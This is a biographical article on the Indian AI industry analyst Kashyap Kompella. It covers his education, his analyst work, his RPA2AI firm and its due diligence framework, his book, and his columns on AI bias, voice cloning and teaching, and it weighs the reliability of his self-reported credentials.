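# Kashyap Kompella: Career and Public Views on Artificial Intelligence

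## Education and work before 2018

Kashyap Kompella is an Indian technology industry analyst, author and teacher who works from Bangalore. Since 2018 he has run RPA2AI Research, a firm he founded to advise companies and investors on automation and artificial intelligence. He trained as an engineer. Before moving into AI, he worked in banking software, advised on outsourcing, and spent several years reviewing office and marketing software for buyers.

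An industry analyst studies a technology market, compares its products and sells research or advice to buyers, vendors and investors. A company that needs new software may have to choose among twenty suppliers making similar promises, and its staff will have used one or two of the products at most. The analyst interviews users, checks each product against the same criteria and reports which kind of customer it suits.

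Kompella's later work centres on two such markets, robotic process automation (RPA) and enterprise AI. RPA software follows set rules to carry out repetitive office tasks, often using the same screens a clerk would. In a December 2019 article excerpted on his Document Media author page, Kompella called RPA "Dilbert's dream come true", after the comic-strip office worker, because it takes over the boring parts of a job. Enterprise AI is the use of AI inside large organisations, for example to sort an insurer's claims, rather than in consumer products or basic research.

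Most of the dates for his early career come from *Kashyap Kompella*, a profile on Thinkers360, a website that ranks business experts. Kompella evidently filled it in himself, since he explains in two entries under "Advisory Board Memberships" that he holds no board seat and chose the closest category available. Many entries are dated 1 January, so only the year is informative. Publishers and event organisers repeat the same facts in biographies that he probably also supplied. A few points have firmer support, mainly from a 2008 conference programme and a former employer's press releases.

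### Education

Kompella took a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at BITS Pilani, a private university in Rajasthan, and then an MBA in strategic marketing at the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad. Rosenverse's *Kashyap Kompella*, an undated speaker biography from his time as a software reviewer, lists both degrees, but he gives no year for either. The earliest dated item he lists is a March 2007 certificate course in venture capital and private equity, which London Business School professors taught with the Indian School of Business.

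In mid-2011 he completed a Master of Business Laws and a postgraduate diploma in intellectual property law, which covers patents, copyright and trademarks, at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. The master's is a distance-learning degree that teaches managers and lawyers to recognise legal risk in business decisions. It does not qualify its holder to practise as an advocate, which requires a separate law degree in India.

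In his diploma dissertation, *Valuation of Patents - A Critical Analysis*, he set out to build a practical method for estimating what a patent is worth from the working knowledge of lawyers, financiers and technologists. A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention. Valuing one requires all three kinds of knowledge because its price depends on whether it would survive a court challenge, how much income it protects and how easily a competitor's engineers could design around it.

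In June 2014 Kompella received a Graduate Certificate in Public Policy from the Takshashila Institution, a policy school and think tank in Bangalore. Its courses cover policy analysis, economic reasoning and dealing with the media. He said he studied for the certificate because regulation had become a leading worry for company boards in technology. In August 2017 he received the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter, a professional qualification for investment analysts. The CFA Institute, an international association of investment professionals, awards it to people who pass three examinations and have relevant work experience. He had passed the examinations some time earlier, since the Rosenverse biography describes him as having completed all three levels but not yet holding the charter.

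His list also includes shorter courses: social psychology online from Wesleyan University and ten days on book publishing, both in 2013, and a 200-hour yoga teacher's certificate in 2016. He has used the yoga training in masterclasses on corporate strategy and AI. Analytics Insight's *Kashyap Kompella, CFA*, a flattering magazine profile from 2020, calls all this an "Ivy-League education", but he attended none of the eight American universities in the Ivy League.

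### Wipro and Information Services Group

His first known employer was i-flex, an Indian maker of banking software that is now Oracle Financial Services Software, where he worked in product development. He later joined Wipro, one of India's large IT services companies. According to Rosenverse, he founded Wipro's usability and design practice (a consulting team with one speciality). He was also a senior manager in the group that built internal web portals and content systems for clients. Document Media gives his role at Wipro simply as "Practice Head".

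After Wipro, he became a senior advisor at Information Services Group (ISG), an American outsourcing consultancy. He advised large organisations on which work to send abroad, how their offshore offices performed compared with others, and what technology to plan for. He also headed the firm's research practice in India.

His public biographies don't give dates for his jobs at Wipro or ISG. *Emerging India* (2008), the programme of a Strategic Management Society conference in Hyderabad, lists him under "TPI India" for a session on 13 December 2008. ISG had bought TPI, an outsourcing adviser, in November 2007, according to Daily Research News Online, so he was working for an ISG company by the end of 2008. If the order of jobs in the Rosenverse biography is right, he had left Wipro by then. Analytics Insight credited him with twenty years' experience in 2020, which would mean that he started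 his career around 2000 and worked at i-flex and Wipro between then and 2008.

At the conference, he was co-author of a paper with Rekha Rao and Gerard George of Imperial College London. They examined public-private partnerships in Indian infrastructure, in which a government and private companies jointly build projects that often cost a billion dollars or more. The partners must agree in the contract who bears each risk, such as the loss if a toll road draws half the expected traffic. The three studied Indian cases where the parties had divided the risks successfully and used them to develop a model of how several partners can work together. It is the only conference paper on his own list.

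### Real Story Group

By January 2012 Kompella was an analyst at Real Story Group, an American research firm formerly called CMS Watch. Its policy is to sell only to organisations that buy technology and to take no work from the vendors it evaluates. The firm's press releases list him as "Analyst" in 2012 and 2013, "Senior Analyst" by June 2014 and "Research Director" in 2016. According to Rosenverse, he was also the firm's in-house data scientist and led its quantitative research.

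The firm's main product was a series of evaluation reports for subscribers. Each was a book-length survey of one kind of software, which the firm revised regularly. Kompella lists five of these reports on Thinkers360.

| Subject of the report | His role | Years | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace collaboration and social networking | Lead analyst | 2012–2017 | 400–500 |
| Broadcast and media asset management | Lead analyst | 2012–2015 | 215 |
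| Digital and marketing asset management | Co-author | 2012–2016 | 500 |
| Enterprise mobile platforms | Co-author | 2013–2015 | 225 |
| Marketing automation | Lead analyst | 2014–2017 | 300 or more |

His page counts do not always match the firm's. Real Story Group listed the media report at 178 pages when announcing it in *Media Asset Management Technology Is Now Mission Critical for Media Companies* (2012), and listed the mobile report at 205 pages (Real Story Group, 2013). The analysts kept revising and adding to the reports, so he may have been counting later editions.

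The media report is typical of the work. Media asset management software stores a broadcaster's video and moves it between editing, archive and transmission. The analysts interviewed users and compared the features of products from eleven vendors. They found that the products were complex and expensive and that projects often failed. Kompella advised buyers to expect heavy customisation whichever product they chose.

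The volume contained more than vendor reviews. Real Story Group's web post *Peeling the layers of our Broadcast and Media Asset Management Research* describes customers who trained new staff with the explanatory chapters. One section covered hidden costs, for managers who had to justify a budget, and another covered pitfalls, drawing on reports from earlier buyers.

Several of these reports dealt with whether a company should buy everything from one large supplier or combine products from several small ones. *Major Collaboration / Social Platforms Coming Up Short on Business Applications*, published by Real Story Group in January 2012, presented the firm's review of nineteen vendors of collaboration software. The firm had listed ten things companies wanted from such software, including project workspaces, staff question-and-answer pages and a way to find in-house experts. The big platforms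 from Microsoft, IBM and Oracle offered few of the ten in finished form, while smaller vendors sold polished tools for one or two. Kompella warned that a company that mixed vendors might later find its employees with "splintered profiles and disconnected activity streams", their conversations scattered across unconnected systems.

Over the next few years he increasingly favored mixing products. In 2013 he said that no mobile platform was best for both customer and employee apps, so buyers had to decide which mattered more. By 2014 the collaboration report had reached 494 pages and covered 25 vendors. In Real Story Group's *Advisory* that year, he argued that Microsoft had in effect conceded the weakness of SharePoint, its document-sharing product, by buying the social network Yammer, and that companies now only had to choose what to add to SharePoint.

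Kompella led the marketing software research at Real Story Group that produced the nine-page briefing *2015 Marketing Automation and Social Software Technology Market Analysis* (2015). Large vendors were advertising complete, fully integrated marketing suites, which the briefing compared to the Himalayan Yeti, often rumoured but never found on a closer look.

Real Story Group also surveyed buyers. In *Customers Are Dissatisfied with Social-Collaboration Technology, but Fail to Exploit Full Capabilities* (2014), respondents ranked lack of executive support and poor take-up by staff as bigger problems than any technical fault. Kompella pointed out that nearly all of the companies had email on employees' phones, but only 7 per cent had their internal social network there. Two-thirds of the SharePoint customers made little or no use of Yammer, the addition Microsoft had bought.

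Real Story Group surveyed nearly 150 people in charge of social-collaboration systems in early 2016 for *New Research Suggests Social-Collaboration Technology Is Underachieving in the Enterprise*. They reported finishing two-thirds of their projects as planned, but 45 per cent said their organisations underused the tools. Kompella blamed older software and a lack of "design-thinking", meaning that companies had not started from what employees needed to do. The percentages are best treated as rough because managers were judging their own organisations and the firm sold advice on this problem.

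Vendors did not pay the analyst firm, but they could use its favourable reviews as publicity. Traction Software, a small maker of collaboration tools, publicised Kompella's assessment of its product in *Real Story Group's Updated Traction TeamPage Evaluation* (2013). The company's Greg Lloyd did so again in *Traction continues to punch above its weight* (2015), taking the title from Kompella's verdict and telling readers where to get the full report. This publicity was also free advertising for the analyst firm.

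Kompella remained affiliated with Real Story Group after he set up his own firm. Real Story Group's *Our Team* page lists him as a contributing analyst for asset management, marketing automation and online commerce.

### GreenVeda and Pricology

Kompella had already tried to build an AI product himself. In 2011, the year of his law qualifications, he co-founded GreenVeda Edusights, a start-up that lasted about fifteen months. If it began in January, its last months overlapped with his first at Real Story Group. His partner seems to have been a colleague, Prabhash Thakur, though Analytics Insight does not name the company.

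They made three prototypes to find out whether anyone would pay for them. One was Social Styler, an image-recognition app for hair salons, which they built with OpenCV, a free software library for analysing pictures. This was just before deep learning became the dominant method in the field. In deep learning, a many-layered neural network learns what to look for in an image from large numbers of examples. Developers then had to do much more of this work by hand, choosing which edges, colours or shapes the program should measure.

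GreenVeda failed, and Kompella does not say why. He writes on Thinkers360 that it taught him the "actual nitty-gritty" of developing AI products, and that this has since helped him as a consultant to tell hype from reality. In 2020 he told Analytics Insight that he and his colleagues were still "hands-on technologists" and that clients believed them more readily because of it. These claims promote his consulting work, but the lesson is a reasonable one to draw from fifteen months of trying to get a computer to recognise things in photographs with the tools of 2011.

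He co-founded a second company, Pricology, in June 2017. It sold pricing research and advice to companies that sell to other businesses, especially providers of online software subscriptions, cloud services and professional services. Prices for such products are hard to base on costs because one more subscriber costs the seller very little. Pricology offered data analysis and its own machine-learning methods instead. Kompella describes the firm as "in hibernation" while its founders promote another venture in AI and automation.

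Analytics Insight calls the computer-vision start-up Kompella's first venture and RPA2AI Research his second, but his own list has two companies before RPA2AI Research, GreenVeda and Pricology. Perhaps he no longer counted Pricology, which had been active for only a few months when he started the next firm.

His writing was turning towards AI in the same months. In 2016 he had produced guides to managing websites and other digital channels for nonprofits, hospitals, universities and publishers. The articles he lists for 2017 include one from June on machine learning in marketing and one from October on whether software could detect fake news. In the October article, he suggested that software should flag doubtful items and human checkers should judge them. In November he published ten recommendations for companies drawing up an AI strategy.

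## RPA2AI Research and its advisory work, from 2018

Kompella founded RPA2AI Research in January 2018, two months after he published his ten recommendations on AI strategy. The name evidently means "from robotic process automation (RPA) to AI". He called RPA a bridge to AI in the title of a later article for Document Media.

According to Analytics Insight in 2020, the firm specialises in due diligence on AI, which means checking a company's technology before an investor or buyer commits money. Its customers for this work are venture capital firms, private equity companies and corporate acquisitions departments. It offers large organisations an "on-demand Chief AI Officer", an outside adviser on strategy, ethics, the choice of technology and the changes staff will have to make. By 2020 it had also started working with governments and industry bodies on AI policy. It is based in Bangalore,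 but most of its customers are abroad. American partners bring in the business, and the firm serves clients through a network in Bangalore, Boston, Washington and New Delhi.

All of this is the firm's own account. Later biographies on the websites of Stanford University's AI institute, TechTarget and the India Speakers Bureau describe the firm in almost identical words, so they count as one source. None of them names a corporate client of RPA2AI. Thinkers360 puts the staff at 11 to 50, but the same box gives 2024 as the founding year. Analytics Insight mentions two colleagues with PhDs. Kompella told the magazine that the firm competes with some of the largest consulting firms and wins. That may well be true of particular contracts, but he did not identify any.

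Journalists have cited Kompella as an analyst. In April 2020, the French technology site LeMagIT quoted him on an update to PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. That September, he explained in another report how Unilever could compare satellite images over time to detect deforestation by its suppliers.

### Due diligence on AI products

The firm's first listed product, in February 2018, was a guide to pricing internet-connected goods, a subject close to Pricology's. The due diligence framework followed on 20 March. Kompella complained that sellers were applying the term AI to loosely related technology, and that in many products the AI was not central to what the customer was buying. The framework was a 25-point analysis for looking "under the hood" of such a product and judging how well it might eventually work.

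Sellers had a financial reason to exaggerate. In *Due Diligence for Investments in AI*, a slide presentation to the CFA Society in Bangalore, Kompella (2020) compared typical early funding rounds using figures adapted from the venture capital firm Point Nine. An ordinary online-software start-up had about $100,000 in annual subscription revenue and a valuation of $5 million. An AI start-up could get $10 million with only customers paying for a trial. Kompella included an old industry joke that a product is AI when the founders are raising money, machine learning when they are hiring, and regression when somebody has to build it. Regression fits a line or curve to past data and is much older than computers.

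His Thinkers360 entry does not list the 25 points, but the slides give nine headings for judging the machine learning in a product, with about eighteen questions in total. These may be a shortened version of the 25 points.

| Heading | What the investor asks |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which features use machine learning, and what do they gain over other methods? |
| Data | Which datasets did the developers use, and what data must the customer supply? |
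| Components | Which parts are open-source or from other companies, and which are the firm's own? |
| Architecture | What are the product's modules, and how does work flow between them? |
| Methods | Which machine learning methods does it use, and which research papers support the choice? |
| Evaluation | Which measures do the developers use to judge the model? |
| Continuous improvement | Does the model keep learning, how do the developers monitor its performance and when do they retrain it? |
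| System performance | How long does training take, what does it cost, and how fast and costly is each use? |
| Privacy and explainability | How does the company protect data, and can the system give a reason for its recommendations? |

Suppose a start-up says its AI approves insurance claims. If the software only compares each claim with a fixed limit, it contains no machine learning, and an investor would learn this from the scope questions. If it does contain a trained model, the investor still needs to know whether the model beats the fixed limit. The investor might also learn from the question about components that the whole model came from a free library, which any competitor could download. Then the start-up's main asset may be its data, and Kompella's slides list proprietary data as an AI company's protection against rivals. But if every new insurer has to hand over years of its own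 labelled claims before the product works, sales will be slow.

Kompella recommended comparing the model itself with a public benchmark. His example was ResNet-50, a well-known neural network that identifies the subject of a photograph with about 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A start-up selling image recognition should be able to explain how its system compares. He gave similar benchmarks for speech recognition, measured by the share of words the system gets wrong, and for judging whether a film review is favourable. A good benchmark score is not enough, because an insurer's photographs of dented cars, for example, may look little like the pictures in ImageNet.

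Kompella had three tests of whether a product could survive commercially: accuracy, speed in both training and using the model, and cost, including rented computers and electricity. A very accurate model can still lose money if each answer costs more than the customer pays. His firm had already been a supporting organisation of MLPerf, a group of companies and university researchers that designs speed tests for machine learning hardware and software, since August 2018.

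Kompella told the audience that due diligence, which he called part art and part science, should influence both the decision to invest and the price. His slides show why a technical examination is not enough to decide either. In his sketch of a venture fund, fifteen investments produce two jackpots, four acceptable results and nine flops over seven to ten years. He asked whether simple technology and a big opportunity might be enough for a "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion. If so, a product could fail his AI questions and still make its investors rich. The questions are more useful for deciding whether a company deserves the extra $5 million that the AI label brings.

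Some of the presentation is out of date, because many start-ups now build on a large model rented from another company and have no training costs of their own to report. The question about whose components they use has become more important, since the supplier can raise its price or launch a competing product.

### Lists of software vendors

In September 2018 RPA2AI produced RPA50, a list of companies selling robotic process automation. Kompella described it as the most comprehensive such list to date. Capture50 followed in October and covered intelligent capture software, which extracts usable data from documents such as scanned invoices. The two markets are related because a software robot can copy an invoice total from one system to another but needs other software to find the total on a scanned page.

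In February 2020 he added Enterprise Search 50, on software that searches a company's own files. He promised to analyze both the products and the AI inside them. He had listed a similar project on workplace software, EmpEx 200, among his work for Real Story Group in 2017. A list of fifty names helps a buyer who does not know the market, but it is a much smaller project than the 500-page evaluations he used to work on at Real Story Group.

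### *Practical Artificial Intelligence*

Kompella's first book on AI was *Practical Artificial Intelligence: An Enterprise Playbook* (2019), a 140-page paperback that he wrote with Alan Pelz-Sharpe, the founder of the American analyst firm Deep Analysis. Its publisher, Deep Publishing, was probably Pelz-Sharpe's own imprint, judging by the name. A print-on-demand edition was available in India for 249 rupees. An audiobook came out in November 2020.

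The book is for managers without technical training. Kompella told Analytics Insight that many of them find AI intimidating even though they are in charge of their organisations' AI projects. The book explains the main forms of AI, how to plan a strategy, how to run a project and when to avoid using AI.

Its central argument is that AI projects "are structured and run very differently from traditional IT projects" and that their failures are severe. In a traditional project, the team can write down what the software must do and test whether it does. A machine learning system learns from examples and will get some answers wrong. The team cannot know the error rate until it has collected the data and trained the model, and the rate can rise later if customers or products change. Kompella made a related point in his 2020 slides with a diagram of ten boxes, only one of which was machine learning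 code. The others included collecting and checking data, running servers and monitoring the results, so a manager who budgets only for the programming will miss most of the work.

The book treats algorithmic bias as part of the "dark side of AI" and as a business risk that managers can control, alongside other costly mistakes. Bias here means repeated errors that are unfair to a group of people, as when a hiring system keeps marking down qualified women. In an EContent article five days before the book's publication, Kompella argued for addressing bias when designing an application. He added in a January 2021 podcast interview with Mike Kavis about the book that people must stay constantly involved and that good governance helps prevent both bias and failed projects. Human involvement may not be enough by itself, because a clerk who reviews one rejected applicant at a time can find each decision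 reasonable and never notice that the system rejects one group more often.

Kompella and several of his hosts call the book a bestseller. The label goes back to a Thinkers360 entry dated 15 September 2019, in which he says it ranked first on Amazon among books on AI. The paperback had come out two weeks earlier. Amazon bases its category rankings on recent sales and updates them often, so a burst of orders can briefly put a specialist title first. He gives no sales figures. Later biographies, including TechTarget's, use the word "bestseller" without mentioning Amazon.

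### Advisory and committee posts

Kompella also advises individual companies. In May 2018 he became technology adviser to Gemba Capital, an Indian investor in startups that have already raised their first funding. He helps with due diligence and estimates the market for possible investments, services RPA2AI also sells. Elsewhere in his profile he describes himself as a venture partner at Gemba.

In January 2019 he became a strategic adviser to Deep Analysis, Pelz-Sharpe's firm, which studies software for managing information and automating office processes. He took a similar post that month at Altview Advisory, another technology analyst firm, and another in July 2020 at Digital Alpha, a New York company that sells technology and consulting services. The India Speakers Bureau also lists him as an adviser to iDreamCareer, an Indian careers-guidance business. These posts come from his own lists,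 which don't give his pay or hours.

The RPA2AI slides carry the slogan "Practical. Unbiased. Trusted." The firm's position is more complicated than that of Real Story Group, which took no work from the vendors it reviewed, because Kompella advises organisations that buy technology, investors who profit from it and start-ups that sell it. A buyer would want to know whether he had ties to any shortlisted company. His biographies do not explain how he handles such cases, though he told Analytics Insight that the firm often turns down work it cannot deliver and sometimes recommends a competitor.

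His committee work has mostly been with the IEEE, an international association of engineers. In 2013 he sat on the executive committee of its power and energy society in Bangalore, which held a conference on fair access to energy and coordinated a position paper on smart grids. In July 2019 he joined a committee on ethical AI for business, part of the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design programme. The programme aims to get engineers to consider ethical questions while they are designing a system, and the committee's task was to apply that approach to companies. He has also co-chaired the economics and regulation committee of Planet Positive 2030, an IEEE sustainability project.

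### Awards and rankings

Kompella's biographies often describe him as one of the world's top ten thought leaders on AI, a ranking by Thinkers360. The site scores its members with what it calls a patent-pending algorithm. His profile shows 1,453 points: 395 as an entrepreneur, 392 as an author, 255 for academic work, 212 as an influencer and 199 as a speaker. The profile does not show how the algorithm weighs each item, but these headings match the kinds of entry that members add, such as books, talks and companies founded. The ranking therefore probably favours people who do a lot and record it carefully. GreenVeda, which failed, has an entry under "Founders". Thinkers360 also put *Practical Artificial Intelligence* on two lists of recommended business and technology books, both drawn from its members' work.

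Analytics Insight named him one of "The 10 Most Innovative Global AI Executives" in February 2020. Its profile gives no selection criteria or judges. It mentions his Thinkers360 ranking as recognition of his work and invites readers to help RPA2AI translate AI teaching material into more languages. Later that month he cited both honours on the second slide of his talk to the CFA Society. They are good publicity, but neither involved an outside assessment of his advice to clients.

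### AI Profs and auditing

In October 2020, Kompella started AI Profs as an offshoot of RPA2AI. He first described it as a "lite-touch" consulting business for companies that wanted some help with AI without hiring a full team of advisers. By the time of his Stanford biography, its stated mission was to teach AI to workers in companies and government.

RPA2AI's services also changed. The 2020 magazine profile mentions strategy and ethics, and the later biographies add AI governance and AI audits. Governance covers the rules and internal procedures that control how an organisation builds and uses AI. In an audit, someone who did not make the AI system checks it against stated criteria. An adviser who helped choose or design a system would have a conflict of interest in auditing it, so a firm that offers both services needs to keep them separate.

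Kompella is a ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor, according to destinationCRM, a trade publication on customer-service technology. ForHumanity is a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems, trains prospective auditors in them and certifies those who pass an exam. The certificate is a private qualification that gives the holder no special legal powers, unlike an accountant's licence to audit company finances. destinationCRM does not say when he earned it or which of ForHumanity's audit schemes it covers.

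Kompella was still running RPA2AI in 2025. That June he wrote for destinationCRM about venture capitalists' interest in voice AI, as the founder of RPA2AI and AI Profs. TechTarget's biography, which mentions a book he published that year, lists him as chief executive of RPA2AI. The page for Henry Stewart Conferences' course *How to Use AI in Day-to-Day Management* mentions the same book and describes RPA2AI's clients as businesses, investors and public organisations, much as Analytics Insight had in 2020.

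## Columns, teaching and talks, 2018 to 2026

Alongside his work at RPA2AI, Kompella has written regularly about AI for readers who use it at work but do not build it. His column for young managers, "Future Tense", began in October 2020 in BusinessLine On Campus, the student section of an Indian business newspaper. He wrote "AI Ethicist" for Information Today, an American magazine for librarians and other information professionals, and "Interact" for Speech Technology, a trade magazine from the same publisher. He also wrote articles for Mint, another Indian business daily, and for EContent, a digital publishing magazine whose annual list of 100 leading companies he helped judge from 2015 to 2018.

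### Explaining AI to managers

For the first "Future Tense" column, Kompella asked GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, what a business manager should understand to apply AI successfully. According to his summary on Thinkers360, he cut the irrelevant parts of the answers, joined the good parts together and left readers to judge whether the AI had got it right. The column was a lively introduction to a program that most of his readers had probably never seen, but it was a poor test because they saw only the passages that Kompella, who knew the subject, had kept.

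The next columns were more conventional. He advised non-technical readers not to let the terminology put them off, because they would pick it up once they understood the ideas. Later in November 2020 he introduced the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E, for some class of tasks T and performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. Kompella liked it because a manager applying it has to settle which decisions the software must make (T), what data to collect (E) and how to evaluate the results (P).

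At a mobile phone company, a program's task might be to pick the 1,000 customers most likely to cancel next month, so that staff can ring them with an offer. The experience is the company's records of past customers, including their bills, their complaints and whether they left. The performance measure could be how many of the 1,000 actually cancel. If the program gets 200 right in a test on old records, and 350 after training on another year's data, it has learned in Mitchell's sense.

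The choice of measure matters here. If 2 per cent of customers leave each month, a program that always predicts that nobody will leave is right 98 per cent of the time but useless to the company. A manager with no technical training can spot this mistake, which is a good argument for teaching managers the definition.

Kompella then applied these ideas to particular departments. In January 2021 he told marketers that AI gave them "turbo-charged tactical tools" but that they still had to think about strategy and understand their customers. That March, as browser makers were restricting third-party cookies, he wrote about the change under the headline "AI to the rescue, in a cookie less world". Advertising firms place these small files on people's computers through many different websites, which lets them follow one person across the web. Third-party cookies have only partly disappeared, since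 Google later dropped its plan to remove them from Chrome, the most widely used browser.

### Algorithmic bias and AI ethics

Deep learning systems can learn human prejudices because their training data often record people's decisions. Kompella began his March 2021 column on algorithmic bias with the reasonable expectation that these systems would be more objective than people, because they analyse vast amounts of data using mathematics, while people have prejudices, some of them unconscious, and can take in only so much information. But if a bank trains lending software on its old loan files, and its staff used to turn down good applicants from one district, the software may learn to treat an address there as a warning. Deleting the address may not help if the applicant's school or local branch gives the same information.

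In *Architecture of Ethical AI Applications*, his August 2019 EContent article, he had warned that such repeated errors can be illegal as well as unfair. The word "repeated" is important because every machine learning model makes some mistakes. For example, one lending system might wrongly reject 5 per cent of good applicants in every group, while a second wrongly rejects 2 per cent of those in the majority and 15 per cent of those in a minority that makes up a fifth of good applicants. The second system's overall error rate is lower, at 4.6 per cent, so a bank that compared only overall rates would buy the biased system.

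Kompella had already written about datasheets and model cards, two documents that help a buyer avoid this, in a 2020 series for Information Today. The March article explained what AI ethics is and why companies need it, and the May article presented the two documents as practical tools.

A datasheet records why a dataset's makers collected it, what it contains, who or what is missing from it, how they gathered and cleaned the data, whether the people in it consented, which uses are suitable and who maintains it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components.

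A model card lists a trained system's developers and version, its intended uses and the uses to avoid, the data used to train and test it, and its known limitations. It also gives test results separately for different groups of people. In the lending example, the rival system's card would show the 2 and the 15 per cent side by side. Both documents depend on the honesty of the people who fill them in, and neither corrects a bias by itself. But they give a buyer specific questions to ask, much like Kompella's own due diligence checklist.

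The July article was about the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Writers on AI often apply it to self-driving cars. Few managers will face such a choice, so the May article was probably more useful to them.

Several of his Speech Technology columns deal with another form of bias, in which software works better for some speakers than for others. For the August 2020 column on speech recognition he adapted Shakespeare: "The fault, dear Siri, is not in our voices, but in our choices". Developers choose the recordings used to train a system, and if they use mostly one accent, it will make more mistakes with others. In another column he objected to treating natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language, as if it meant English alone. He recommended data statements, which are roughly datasheets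 for collections of language and record which languages and dialects a collection contains and who the speakers were. He also called atypical speech, such as speech affected by illness or disability, the "Achilles' heel" of recognition software and argued that accessibility could not be an afterthought.

Explainability is another recurring subject. In January 2019 he told readers of Document Media that some AI systems are "essentially black boxes", whose users cannot see how they work. He later argued for explainable AI in speech technology.

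### Cloned voices and the voice business

Kompella was writing about faked speech by September 2019, when he warned that "deep fakes", convincing imitations made with deep learning, threatened voice apps. He thought then that machines could be both the problem and the solution. In his 2024 Speech Technology article *Voice Cloning Using Artificial Intelligence Is a Pandora's Box*, he was less hopeful about a technical solution.

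He began that column by admitting that many AI products that impress in demonstrations disappoint in use. He wrote that cloned voices do work. They can narrate an audiobook in the author's own voice, dub a film or restore speech to someone who has lost it through illness. But anyone with a short recording of a person can also cheaply make a convincing copy of their voice with easily available tools.

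Faked voices are hard to detect because they give a listener few clues. Kompella pointed out that faked pictures and videos of the time often contained visible mistakes, such as malformed fingers or objects that broke the laws of physics. Audio lacks these visual clues. A poor phone line can also hide small flaws in the sound, and a frightened relative is unlikely to be listening for them. His comparison has dated, since image generators now draw hands well and faked pictures have become harder to spot too.

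Kompella described two frauds. In one, an elderly couple believed their grandson was on the phone asking for cash to get out of trouble. In the other, a couple in New York transferred money after hearing what they took for the voice of a relative held hostage. Such scams are older than AI, as he acknowledged, but a familiar voice makes them more persuasive. He also worried about elections, because 64 countries with nearly half the world's people were due to hold national votes in 2024.

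American regulators had started to respond. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, issued warnings and ran a public competition for ways to detect cloned voices. It said policymakers should prepare other solutions if no workable technology emerged. The Federal Communications Commission declared AI voices in automated phone calls illegal under an existing telephone law.

Kompella saw no single cure and proposed three remedies together:

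- regulation, with clear guidelines for enforcing it
- audio watermarks and digital fingerprints, which AI developers would use to make synthetic speech identifiable
- campaigns to make the public aware of the danger

All three remain partial in 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, a duty originally due to start in August 2026. The American robocall ruling is narrower, and defrauding grandparents is already illegal, so another ban helps only if the police can find the caller. Watermarks identify recordings from companies that add them, but criminals can use cloning programs that don't. For a family, the best defence is still to hang up and ring the relative on a known number.

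Other "Interact" columns concern privacy and new uses of speech technology. In December 2019, after reports that Amazon and Apple staff and contractors had listened to customers' recordings, he argued that smart speaker makers should build in privacy from the start. He later wrote about diagnosing Parkinson's and Alzheimer's early from a patient's voice, and about recognition software that uses a speaker's face as well as the sound.

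His columns from around 2025 are more commercial. In *AI Can Elevate In-Store Music*, Kompella argued that companies spend millions on how their brands look but neglect how their shops sound, and he recommended AI-made music and custom soundscapes. He expected the use of AI in creative work to be contentious but thought that people, machines and music would soon find a new balance. He was more optimistic here than in his voice-cloning column, where he had listed the unauthorised copying of musicians among the legal risks.

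His latest listed column, from June 2025, is *Voice AI Is Fueling Serious Investment Interest*. Kompella (2025) cited an Opus Research estimate that the global voice AI market grew by 25 per cent in 2024, to $5.4 billion. He put the growth down to better technology, demand from companies and changing customer expectations. In an earlier column he had described Alexa, Siri and similar assistants as popular but not profitable, and the growth estimate doesn't show whether they now make money.

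### Teaching

Kompella's first listed courses were for the Association for Intelligent Information Management (AIIM), a professional body for people who manage an organisation's documents and data. Thinkers360 dates all five to the two weeks around New Year 2019. Four were introductions to cloud computing, RPA, blockchain and AI. The RPA course covered the software's limits and which office processes suit it. The fifth, "Practical AI for the Information Professional", went further into choosing tools and suppliers, planning a company's use of AI and interpreting a model's output. For example, if a program gives a document an 80 per cent chance of being an invoice, someone has to decide whether that is high enough to skip a human check.

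In November 2020 Kompella was guest faculty on an executive course in AI and business strategy at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, one of India's leading public business schools. He designed and taught two sessions, one on due diligence and one on funding AI businesses, which drew on his consulting work and included case studies for discussion.

Sources give different titles for his post at BITS School of Management (BITSoM). *A Short & Happy Guide to AI Governance and Regulation* (2026), a California Western School of Law news item about a book launch, calls him a "BITS India Business School Professor". The India Speakers Bureau profile more exactly lists him as "Visiting Faculty" at both BITSoM and the Institute of Directors, which trains company board members. TechTarget's biography also describes him as a visiting professor but does not name a school. "Visiting professor"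 is therefore the safest description, and there is no sign that he holds a permanent chair.

BITSoM is a young business school in Mumbai under BITS Pilani, according to *The P&Q Interview* with its dean in Poets&Quants for Execs. Kompella took his engineering degree at BITS Pilani. The dean, Saravanan Kesavan, told Chaudhary (2025), in *A global classroom in Mumbai*, that visiting teachers taught 90 per cent of its courses. The school opened in 2021, so Kompella cannot have started teaching there before then. He has given guest lectures at the Indian School of Business, where he also studied. Stanford University's AI institute has a short page about him, but it shows no appointment, and the speakers bureau lists Stanford only among the places where he has spoken.

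He also teaches lawyers. In a TechTarget podcast interview from about 2025, *How the legal profession can benefit from AI technology*, he said that law schools were not teaching AI or any other technology, which left "a huge skill gap". He argued that principles of AI ethics reach everyday practice through lawyers. This is plausible because lawyers draft the contracts and company policies that turn principles into duties, though engineers and managers must then carry them out.

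### Talks

In October 2019 Kompella chaired the sessions on robotic process automation and intelligent automation at AI World, a business conference in Boston, and opened them with an overview of the market. Ten days later he was at the Boye conference in Denmark, where the programme lists his talk "Intelligent Automation: The Real Story" on 4 November and, the next day, a workshop in which participants drew up their own automation plans. He also held a session there that combined yoga with a talk on AI.

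As a speaker, Kompella is probably best known for discussing how AI will affect people's jobs. He spoke about its effect on engineering jobs at an IEEE event in October 2019 and made jobs the theme of a TEDx talk, "Artificial Intelligence: Winners and Losers in the Brave New World", in October 2020. Volunteers organise TEDx events locally under licence from TED. Kompella billed the talk as a "laughathon". He explained what AI is not, asked the audience to unlearn some of what they believed, and discussed how students, professionals and countries could prepare. He argued that the outcome depends partly on preparation. In an April 2020 article, he had similarly advised readers to keep learning and adapt to change.

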